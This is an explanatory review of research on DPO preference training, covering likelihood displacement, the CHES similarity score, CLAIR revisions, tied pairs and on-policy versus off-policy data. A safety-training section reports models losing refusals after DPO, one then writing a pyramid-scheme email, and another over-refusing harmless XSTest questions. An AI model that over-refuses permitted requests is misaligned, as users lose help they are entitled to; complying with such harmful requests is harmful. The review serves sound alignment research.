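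### Testing the score on real preference data

The score relies on many simplifications, so its usefulness has to be tested by experiment. Razin and colleagues started with 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 human-labelled pairs in AlpacaFarm, removed unsuitable ones such as those with very long prompts, and computed the score for the rest. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score and selected five subsets of 512: those with the lowest scores, those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and those with the highest scores. They then trained the model on each subset separately, for one pass with $\beta=0.1$, and recorded how the average log-probability of the chosen responses in that subset changed.

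On UltraFeedback, for every model, a subset with a higher CHES score always produced a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses, while the subsets with the lowest scores produced a rise. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed margin.

Two other measures of similarity failed the same test: the edit distance between the two responses, adjusted for length, and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings. Under either measure, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset, and the few decreases were small.

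Each run had only 16 updates (512 pairs in batches of 32), so the test shows which pairs cause an early fall in likelihood, but not whether the same ranking would hold over several epochs. It also measures the effect on the same pairs used for training.

Part of the CHES score's success may come from response length. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, and in pairs with low scores it was often shorter. In current models, the hidden embeddings of different responses tend to have positive inner products, so each extra token in the rejected response usually raises the score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of these inner products were positive.

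A long rejected response could also lower the chosen response's probability simply because more tokens contribute to its gradient, which may make that gradient larger than the chosen response's. Neither alternative measure captures the difference in response length. The comparison therefore shows that CHES beats two other similarity measures, but not how much better it is than counting tokens.

Razin and colleagues avoid this bias when they use the score to filter refusal data. They replace each sum with an average over the response's tokens:

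$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}=\Big\langle\frac{H_w}{|y_w|},\frac{H_l}{|y_l|}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\frac{H_w}{|y_w|}\Big\rVert^2.$$

If the rejected response in the last example also has twice as many tokens as the chosen one, their averages are equal and the score drops from 10 to 0.

A score for one pair also can't measure the interference that Kim and colleagues described between responses with similar meanings in different pairs. This interference could still occur in a dataset of distinct pairs if the prompts covered the same few subjects.

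### The dispute over edit distance

The idea that similar pairs cause displacement is older than the CHES score. Pal and colleagues made the claim in *Smaug* (2024), measuring similarity by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Razin and colleagues report that Pal's team showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can lower the probability of the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues describe the same finding and adopt a key assumption from *Smaug*, that the model assigns shared words a higher probability after the chosen token than after the rejected one.

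Their sentiment experiment supports the claim, but only for responses built from one template. Pairs with longer shared endings were more alike, because the single differing word was a smaller part of the response, and training on them lowered the probability of the chosen response more.

However, their analysis also shows why edit distance alone can't explain whether the chosen response loses probability, because it ignores where the responses differ. Suppose two answers to a sum differ only in one digit, so their edit distance is one. If that digit comes last, no shared words follow it, and by their analysis the chosen response gains probability. If the digit comes first and a long shared explanation follows, the shared words can lose more than the digit gains.

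Edit distance also ignores which response is chosen. Swapping the labels does not change it, but can make the chosen response's probability rise instead of fall. CHES does depend on the labels. With $H_w=(3,1)$ and $H_l=(6,2)$ the score is 10, and after a swap it is $20-40=-20$. Gradient entanglement also depends on the labels, since a small step on one pair lowers the chosen response's probability only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. No symmetric measure of similarity can reproduce this dependence. The inner product of the final hidden embeddings, which also failed in the tests by Razin and colleagues, is symmetric too.

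The two sets of results also cover different ranges of similarity. Responses in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm are free-form answers, and even the 512 closest pairs by edit distance probably differ in far more than a word or two. Edit distance may matter a great deal for almost identical solutions to a mathematics problem but very little for essays. The tests by Razin and colleagues are good evidence against using edit distance to find harmful pairs in general chat data, but they don't refute the results for near-duplicates.

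### The case for minimal differences

Similar pairs have the advantage of making it clearer why one response is better. When two responses differ in many ways, the label doesn't identify which difference mattered. The policy may learn from tone or layout instead of correctness, since learning any difference lowers the loss. For this reason, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the two responses should differ as little as possible beyond what makes one better.

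Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) is a method for producing pairs of similar responses. The policy writes a response, which becomes the rejected one. A stronger model then revises it to improve its clarity, correctness and engagement while keeping most of the text, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In one example, the policy answers that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris. The stronger model corrects the number to three and keeps the response's outline.

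To test CLAIR, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the reviser. CLAIR pairs are mixed because the policy writes the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo revises it to produce the preferred one. The "stronger preferred" dataset, a control, also paired a rejected response from the policy with a preferred one from GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote its response from scratch.

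The first table shows how similar the paired responses were. Token overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either.

| Dataset | Token overlap | Average edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy, with a judge | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy, with a judge | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | 24% | 1,607 |

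D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe CLAIR's lead on these measures as wide, but two samples from the policy overlapped almost as much as a response and its revision. The revisions also differed from the original responses by more than a thousand characters on average, so these pairs were far from near-duplicates. The table also shows a problem with edit distance, since off-policy pairs were closer than on-policy pairs by that measure even though their token overlap was less than half as large.

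The main evaluation was MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, on which the untrained model scored about 41%. The next table gives the gain in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints, first for the June 2024 questions and then for August 2024. The APO-zero loss separately raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, so the chosen response's likelihood can't fall merely because the margin is growing.

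| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 and +5.05 | +7.65 and +5.95 |
| On-policy, with a judge | +4.00 and +5.20 | +4.65 and +5.35 |
| Off-policy, with a judge | +1.10 and +4.30 | +0.80 and +4.65 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 and −3.10 | −1.70 and −4.85 |

CLAIR's headline gain of 7.65 points depended on APO-zero. With ordinary DPO, the revised pairs did no better than pairs of samples from the policy, and on the June questions they did worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also chose each best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark they reported, which inflates every result. The averages over all 18 checkpoints show a similar pattern. On the June questions, CLAIR averaged +2.93 with APO-zero and −1.68 with DPO.

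On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses, on-policy pairs produced a slightly larger gain than CLAIR even with APO-zero (5.51 against 5.08).

The comparison with the control is stronger evidence that minimal differences help, and it holds for DPO too. In both datasets the policy wrote the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen one. With DPO, the best checkpoint trained on revisions beat the best one trained on independent responses by 5.55 points on the June questions and 8.15 on the August questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the independent responses alone improved the model by 2.45 and 5.05 points at the best checkpoint, so the harm in DPO came from contrasting them with the policy's own writing. This suggests that the policy learned from irrelevant differences between the two models.

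### Reconciling the findings

A policy can learn the intended difference from a pair even as the chosen response becomes less probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset and found that they changed in very similar ways during training on CLAIR and on the control, even though the two had opposite effects on the benchmark. Changes in log-probability therefore reveal little about which difference between the responses the policy has learned.

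It may still explain why DPO gained much less from CLAIR than it could have. DPO's implicit rewards resembled those of APO-zero early in training, but later resembled those of APO-down, a loss designed to lower the likelihood of both responses. Lowering both is a poor outcome when the chosen response is better than anything the policy would usually write, and training on the CLAIR pairs with APO-down made the model worse. But DPO behaved this way on all four datasets, including the control, whose pairs are dissimilar, so similarity can't be the only cause of the decline. The gains with APO-zero suggest that small differences are valuable if the loss doesn't lower the likelihood of the chosen response.

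"Similar" also means different things in these studies. "No" and "Never" are different words that give the same answer, so a preference between them carries almost no information about what the model should say. A response and its corrected revision share most of their outline but differ in what matters. The opposing recommendations mostly concern different pairs. Razin and colleagues advise developers to choose pairs with clearly distinct preferences, while CLAIR removes differences that are irrelevant to the preference.

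Removing irrelevant differences between the two responses doesn't entirely solve the problem. In the sentiment experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the responses differed only in their opposite answers, "Positive" and "Negative", but the chosen response still lost probability when shared words followed. A pair that differs only in the relevant word can therefore mark the preference very clearly and still be a poor training example for DPO.

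CLAIR pairs may avoid the worst likelihood displacement because of their length. The published example of a revision is longer than the original, and DPO on CLAIR pairs lengthened the model's responses by 966 characters on average at its two best checkpoints, which suggests that the chosen responses were usually longer. Longer chosen responses tend to lower the CHES score, so revised pairs might score low despite their shared wording. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured similarity only by tokens and characters, so this can't be confirmed from their figures. Scoring the same revised pairs with CHES, with and without the adjustment for length, would test it directly.

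## When the lost probability does harm

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes". Razin and colleagues tested whether the same failure occurs with whole responses. They used DPO to train two chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and both models then refused far less often than before.

### Training models to refuse

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues started with 450 prompts, dropped 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled responses, and used 85% of the rest, about 370, for training. The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these requests.

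For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A second model judged whether each response was a refusal. If only one was, it became the chosen response. If both or neither were refusals, the reward model PairRM chose between them. They then ran one pass of DPO with $\beta=0.1$ and a batch size of 32, about a dozen updates in total.

On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The common trade-off between helpfulness and caution in safety training can't explain these drops, because the only aim here was refusal.

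For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's responses were refusals that ended with the same offer of other help. After DPO training on pairs like this one, the model wrote the email.

Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals to find out which lowered the refusal rate. Both did, as the full dataset had. The result for refusal pairs fits catastrophic displacement, but the result for non-refusal pairs is harder to explain. When both responses comply with the request, the chosen response that loses probability is itself harmful, so refusals could have become more likely. Perhaps those pairs made refusals less likely on other prompts, but refusal rates alone can't show whether they did.

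### Why a well-behaved policy produces ties

Suppose a policy behaves well on a prompt with probability $q$, and a developer samples two responses. The chance of getting one good and one bad response is $2q(1-q)$, which shrinks as the policy improves once $q$ is above $1/2$.

| Chance that a response is good | Two good | One of each | Two bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.0025 |
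| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Only pairs with one refusal and one compliant response train the policy toward what the developer wants. In every other pair, the label depends on the tie-breaker. Ties are even more common when the refusal rate varies between prompts. For example, a policy that always refuses some requests and always grants others never produces an informative pair.

The same arithmetic applies to honesty, or to any property that a response either has or lacks. If a policy already answers truthfully 95% of the time, a judge who checks only for truthfulness will find no difference in about 90% of the pairs. Each successful round of iterative DPO then leaves fewer informative pairs for the next. Drawing more responses per prompt helps, because going from two to eight raises the chance that at least one is untruthful from about 10% to 34%.

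Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random instead of with PairRM, so the harm didn't require any preference PairRM might have for features that go against refusal, such as a more accommodating tone.

With random labels, the first DPO gradient on a pair is zero when averaged over the two possible labels. But each pair gets only one label, and the policy learns to fit it. Any resulting change in the policy's distribution away from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own responses, most of which were refusals here. Training on random labels is therefore not neutral for a policy that already behaves well, though this doesn't prove that the refusal rate must fall, since one refusal can lose probability to another.

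### Remedies for the fall in refusals

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a high likelihood for the chosen response. The second replaced the on-policy pairs with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each containing one refusal and one non-refusal. These responses came from many models, and people had labelled them. The third kept only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, meaning the pairs whose two responses the model represented least similarly.

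The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all on-policy pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| With a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

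The supervised term prevented both the displacement and the loss of refusals. Filtering produced a higher refusal rate than the supervised term did, although the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. Other refusals must have gained enough probability to compensate. A developer who judged these runs by the likelihood of the chosen responses would therefore have ranked the filtered run below the supervised one, despite its higher refusal rate.

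The pairs that the filter kept tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. Tied pairs had higher scores, so the filter removed most of them without using the judge's labels. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

The filtered dataset had only about 18 pairs, 5 per cent of the original 370. That is less than one batch, so a single pass takes one update instead of a dozen. Fewer updates could explain why refusals didn't collapse, but not why they rose. Training on 18 randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the benefit came from selecting pairs by CHES score.

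On-policy sampling didn't prevent the harm in this experiment, since the pairs that caused it were sampled from the model being trained. But the results don't show that off-policy pairs are safer. The gold pairs differed from the original ones in who wrote the responses, who labelled them and whether they contained a real contrast, and Razin and colleagues trained on them with a learning rate five times lower. The filtered pairs are a more informative comparison because they were also on-policy. They raised the refusal rate, so the contrast within a pair seems to have mattered more than where the pair came from.

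Discarding 95% of the data is a serious drawback in a larger project. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, cite the refusal result but object that similar pairs may still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the policy and checks whether each one raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It combines the results into an update, so a similar pair can contribute without entering the DPO loss. They report better win rates than existing methods on several model families, with likelihood changes consistent with less displacement.

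### Tied pairs in translation and summarisation

Ties don't always do this much damage. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately added them to ordinary preference data. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with DPO, then for each prompt treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward margin as a tie.

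Adding the tied pairs lowered the quality of both translations and summaries. At almost any given distance from the reference model, the policy trained only on clear pairs did better. But the ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model, an effect that Chen, Yang and colleagues explain with a formula for the ideal DPO policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

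Here $\gamma$ is the true probability that a judge prefers the chosen response. For a tie, $\gamma$ is 0.5, the last factor is 1, and the policy should keep its original ratio. A slight preference requires a large change. With $\gamma=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the ratio should grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

The formula describes a policy trained on many judgments of the same pair. If a tied pair appears once with one label, the DPO loss treats the preference as certain and keeps decreasing as the margin widens. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that real ties will keep the policy from changing, and they didn't in the refusal experiment.

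The proportion of tied pairs may explain part of the difference. Every sentence in the translation data had a clear pair as well as a tied one, and ties made up only about 15% of the summary data. In the refusal data, over 70% of the pairs were ties between two refusals. Lost probability also does less harm in translation, since it can move from one good translation to another.

Developers commonly avoid the problem by discarding ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who removed pairs with similar responses before DPO. Chen and Yang's team instead keeps ties and labels them as ties. In one version, they use a preference model that gives two equally good responses a 50% chance of a tie and each a 25% chance of winning. Training on a pair labelled as a tie then pushes the difference between the implicit rewards towards zero. This change let them add tied pairs without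 the loss of quality seen under ordinary DPO.

### Other experiments on safety training

Later work shows that on-policy pairs can also make models safer. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts. They tested the models on harmful requests from AdvBench, a test of resistance to attack, and measured how often GPT-4o gave the responses its worst score for harmfulness. All six models had the lowest rate when trained on pairs in which the policy generated both responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst.

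The figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the pairing mattered:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy | 16% |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Policy | 56% |
| Original dataset | Policy | 64% |

The second and fourth rows use the same source of chosen responses, but replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the policy's own more than doubled the success rate of attacks. Mixed pairs also did worst in the other five models. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that these policies learned superficial differences between the two sources of responses. The loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which is consistent with this explanation.

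However, the advantage of on-policy pairs depends on the measure. A second test used stock refusal phrases instead of GPT-4o's judgment, and on that test, pairs selected from a pool of eleven models did at least as well as on-policy pairs for every model tested.

These results may be compatible with those of Razin and colleagues. In both experiments the policy wrote both responses, but the teams selected pairs differently. Razin's team drew two samples and mostly got two refusals, while Wang's team drew several and kept those with the highest and lowest reward model scores, which leaves fewer near-ties. Wang's team also tested how easily a simple classifier could tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Attacks succeeded least often after training on pairs of moderate difficulty, while both the easiest and hardest pairs gave poor results. Wang's team attributes the poor results from the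 hardest pairs to weak or contradictory labels, not displacement, but the practical advice to avoid pairs without a real contrast is the same.

DPO can also make a model refuse too much. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model trained on pairs built for safety gave safe responses to 94.2% of WildChat prompts, up from 86.0%. But its accuracy on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless questions that look dangerous, fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. With a standard method of selecting pairs from samples, safety reached 100% and accuracy on harmless questions fell as low as 51.8%. The collapse in refusals is therefore one possible outcome of safety training with DPO, and Razin and colleagues don't claim it is universal. Their evidence comes from two small models, a few hundred prompts and a single training goal. They also used the highest learning rate at which training stayed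 stable, which probably made the changes larger than a cautious developer would see.

### When a falling likelihood is harmless

Developers have used DPO successfully for general chat for years, even though it often lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign in this setting. *DPO-Shift* (2025), however, reports that the average likelihood of chosen responses also falls on test data, and warns that this may harm a model's ability to generalise.

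Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether a higher likelihood makes a better model. They trained versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs, using DPO, IPO and a third, margin-based loss, each with six settings. During training, they recorded the average log-probability per token of the chosen responses in a validation set. They then generated answers to 433 other prompts and used a reward model to compare these with answers from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

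Models performed best when the likelihood of the chosen responses was moderate. A curve with a single bend fitted the relationship between this likelihood and win probability about 25% better than a straight line for both model sizes. The best models also didn't combine the highest likelihood for chosen responses with the lowest for rejected ones. With DPO and IPO, models with very wide margins between the two tended to give worse answers, especially after 1,000 steps. Response length didn't explain the pattern, as it had no significant correlation with the likelihood of the chosen responses.

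Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood to more varied output. Models that assigned less probability to the chosen responses used a wider range of phrases across their answers, and early in training this variety correlated with a higher win probability.

The evidence is mostly correlational. A curve always fits at least as well as a straight line, although a gain of 25% is large. Many of the points also come from successive stages of the same runs. Different settings change how far the policy moves from the reference model, so the lower likelihood may not itself have improved the answers. Still, the results show that a high likelihood for chosen responses is a poor guide to quality in chat.

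A fall in a response's log-probability may also come mostly from a few unusual words, in which case the policy may still be likely to write the rest of the response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) links displacement to a small number of outlier tokens.

The chosen response's probability can fall too far even in chat. Shi and colleagues propose watching the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar and low when one dominates. If only two tokens are plausible and the chosen response's token falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, and the policy's output becomes more varied. If that token falls further to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits because the other token now dominates. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy often began to fall at about the same time as the win probability. With the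 third loss, the entropy kept rising, but the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so the model picked unlikely tokens more often and its answers became more random.

### Tasks with few correct answers

The result for factual questions was the opposite of the result for chat. Shi and colleagues tested their models on about 11,600 questions from two general-knowledge datasets, and models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood answered more accurately. The trend held when GPT-4o judged the answers instead of a word-matching program. A question about a date has only one right answer, so any probability lost from that answer goes to wrong ones.

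Lost probability probably does harm in mathematics too. A correct solution can be worded in many ways, so some of the probability it loses may go to other correct solutions. But every step has to be right, so small losses compound. If a policy gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.95, it completes the solution about 60% of the time. If displacement lowers that probability to 0.90, it succeeds about 35% of the time. In a chat response, by contrast, ten slightly different word choices might not affect the quality.

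The pairs are also riskier in mathematics, where incorrect solutions are often nearly correct. In the GRPO experiments by Deng and colleagues, such solutions limited how much the probability of the correct ones rose. Keeping the chosen response likely should therefore matter more for a model that solves equations than for one that writes holiday itineraries.

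## Whether on-policy or off-policy pairs train better models

Most experiments that compare the two sources of pairs measure a win rate, which is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained policy's answers to those of a fixed opponent. In AlpacaEval 2, a widely used test with 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so most researchers report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for length. AlpacaEval scores here are length-controlled win rates in per cent unless stated otherwise.

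### The early case for on-policy pairs

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues argued that on-policy sampling helps most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses, because the policy then has to change a lot and new samples help it do so. If the model already writes those responses often, most training methods will get it to favor them.

The simplest test was a bandit problem, in which the policy gives one response, receives a reward, and the episode ends. The prompt was a single token from a vocabulary of 100, the response had ten tokens, and the reward was the average score of those ten tokens. In one version, the highest-scoring tokens were unlikely under the reference model, and in the other they were likely. In both versions, a policy trained with the IPO loss learned faster and ended with a higher reward when it trained on its own samples instead of a fixed dataset.

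They then trained language models on three tasks that rewarded responses for their length:

- When shorter responses earned more, on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and reached a better result.
- The same was true when they also shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that the data looked unlike the reference model's usual writing.
- When responses of average length earned the most, all methods did about equally well.

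This is good evidence for the general principle but weak evidence about DPO on real preferences. Tajwar and colleagues directly compared on-policy and offline DPO only with the artificial length rewards. On AlpacaFarm, they varied sample freshness only for two other algorithms, both of which achieved higher reward with fresher samples.

Other groups used more realistic preferences. Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a form of on-policy DPO in which a stronger language model labels pairs sampled from the current policy, as described in *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025). *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared such online training with offline training on four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

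Both versions used the IPO loss and differed only in the source of the responses. Offline training used the dataset's own pairs. Online training sampled pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model fitted to the same dataset. A separate "golden" preference model judged the policies' responses against those of a fixed opponent. Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy's win rate depends partly on how far it has moved from its starting point.

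With both online and offline training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model. Online training generally did better at the same distance, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference in best win rate was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so the tuning favoured offline training.

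The advantage is surprising because online training used no additional human judgments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, sampling new actions reveals their true rewards. Here the labels for new samples came from a model trained on the same pairs as the offline policy.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Neither the variety nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained it. The gap also remained with larger policies and with a loss that does not contrast two responses. Offline training did improve when its dataset was generated from a policy close to the starting model, which makes it resemble the first stage of online training.

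They also found that policies trained offline were better at ranking pairs of responses but worse at writing them. A policy ranks a pair by comparing the implicit rewards of its two responses. Suppose a policy initially gives two off-policy responses a probability of $10^{-40}$ each, and training lowers the preferred one to $10^{-42}$ and the other to $10^{-46}$. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but it will almost never write either response. Its output depends on the probabilities of responses outside the pair. With on-policy pairs, training acts on responses that the policy does produce.

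### Results that depend on the model

Sun and colleagues found that on-policy pairs were better for some models and worse for others. They trained each model for one or two rounds, using either UltraFeedback pairs or two of the model's own samples per prompt in each round. PairRM judged both kinds of pairs. Before the second round, they reset the reference model to the latest policy.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, while Zephyr had been through supervised fine-tuning only. Sun's team gave Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the AlpacaEval scores for all five models.

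| Training | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
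| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own samples than from off-policy pairs in every comparison, and two on-policy rounds raised its score from 24.6 to 44.5. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from off-policy pairs as from its own samples. After that off-policy round, its own samples became much more useful. Zephyr scored 33.3 after an off-policy round followed by an on-policy round, compared with 19.2 after two on-policy rounds.

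The three weaker models did better with off-policy pairs from every starting point, but many of the differences are too small to be reliable. If each of the 805 comparisons were a simple win or loss, a win rate of 6% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The Pythia scores differ by less than that within each round. The large differences for Llama-3 and Zephyr are much less likely to be due to chance.

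### The alignment-stage explanation

Sun and colleagues explain these results with what they call the alignment stage assumption. In the first stage, preference injection, the policy has learned little about the judge's preferences and benefits from varied responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy can already write good responses and benefits from high-quality pairs. Sun and colleagues place Llama-3 in the second stage throughout and Phi-2 in the first, while Zephyr moves from the first to the second after a round of off-policy training.

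As a summary of the results, this is circular. A model counts as being in the first stage if off-policy pairs work better for it, so the stage cannot explain why they do. To predict the stage before training, Sun and colleagues propose a boundary test:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the policy and two from the off-policy dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's responses with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons.
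3. If the policy wins more than half of all comparisons, train on its own samples. Otherwise, train on the dataset.

They ran the test on 2,000 prompts and estimated that it takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of DPO. Before any training, the policy's share of wins was 0.62 for Llama-3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2. One round of off-policy training raised Zephyr's share to 0.66, which correctly predicted the switch to on-policy pairs.

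Each of the five models was trained from three starting points (untrained, after an off-policy round and after an on-policy round), which gives 15 comparisons. The test correctly identified the better source in 14 of them, although several of those were close to ties. It was wrong for Zephyr after an on-policy round. PairRM ranked Zephyr's responses above the dataset's 58% of the time, but off-policy training in the next round raised Zephyr's score by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for on-policy training.

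Sun and colleagues attribute the miss to the low quality of Zephyr's samples. When they compared those samples with the dataset's chosen responses and controlled for length, the samples won only 46% of the time. This second comparison used a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and was harder to win because it left out the rejected responses. The test's result can therefore depend on the judge and on which responses the policy's samples are compared with.

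The test does predict which pairs train the better model, but it doesn't need the idea of stages, because in effect it selects whichever source writes better responses. An even simpler rule is to use on-policy pairs when the policy's current AlpacaEval score is above some cutoff between 14 and 20. This rule fits slightly better, sorting all 15 results correctly, but the cutoff was chosen after seeing them and may not hold for other models.

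The claim that varied pairs matter in the first stage is based on a separate experiment with Zephyr. Sun and colleagues built a third set of pairs by sampling two responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses came from a single model, as in on-policy pairs. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a randomly selected Llama-3 response to the dataset's chosen response 59% of the time.

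| Source of pairs | First round | Second round, after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3 | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| Zephyr itself | 13.7 | 33.3 |

In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs did no better than Zephyr's own, despite their higher quality. Being on-policy therefore does not fully explain Zephyr's poor result with its own pairs. Pairs from a single model were less useful at that point, plausibly because they lacked variety.

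The evidence for variety is weaker. Sun and colleagues measured it during training as the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. DPO is designed to change this difference, called the margin, so the measurement mixes a property of the pairs with the effect of training on them. Two samples from one model are also likely to be closer in quality than responses from two different models. Zephyr may have learned little from such pairs because PairRM's labels were less reliable when the responses were similar in quality.

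The second round suggests that being on-policy has some value in itself, since Zephyr's length-adjusted score rose four points more with its own samples than with Llama-3's. Without the adjustment, however, the two policies had almost the same win rate, 36.9 and 37.0.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments with SLiC-HF, another loss that contrasts two responses, and mostly found the same preferences, so the pattern is not specific to DPO. But in one run, training on on-policy pairs cut Llama-3's score from 28.9 to 12.7, even though the model had passed the test for such pairs with a share of 0.66 after an off-policy round. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that on-policy training won't harm the model.

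### Tasks with and without a right answer

The better source may also depend on the task. Li and Khashabi noticed that online training had its smallest advantage on general chat in Tang and colleagues' results. They suspected that on-policy pairs mainly help on tasks with checkable answers. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback pairs or pairs sampled once from the starting model, using the same reward model to judge both, and broke down the AlpacaEval scores by topic.

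| Type of prompt | On-policy score minus off-policy score |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | +5.7 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 |

They found no sign that response length explained the difference. A plausible reason is that a creative writing prompt has many good answers, and a pool of models will cover more of them than a single policy. In mathematics, training on its own mistakes may help the policy more than training on another model's.

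However, the differences are uncertain because each topic covers only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. With 100 prompts on a topic and a win rate of 30%, the standard error of one score would be about 4.6 points. The win rate is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because it counts how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, and a judge can prefer a wrong solution.

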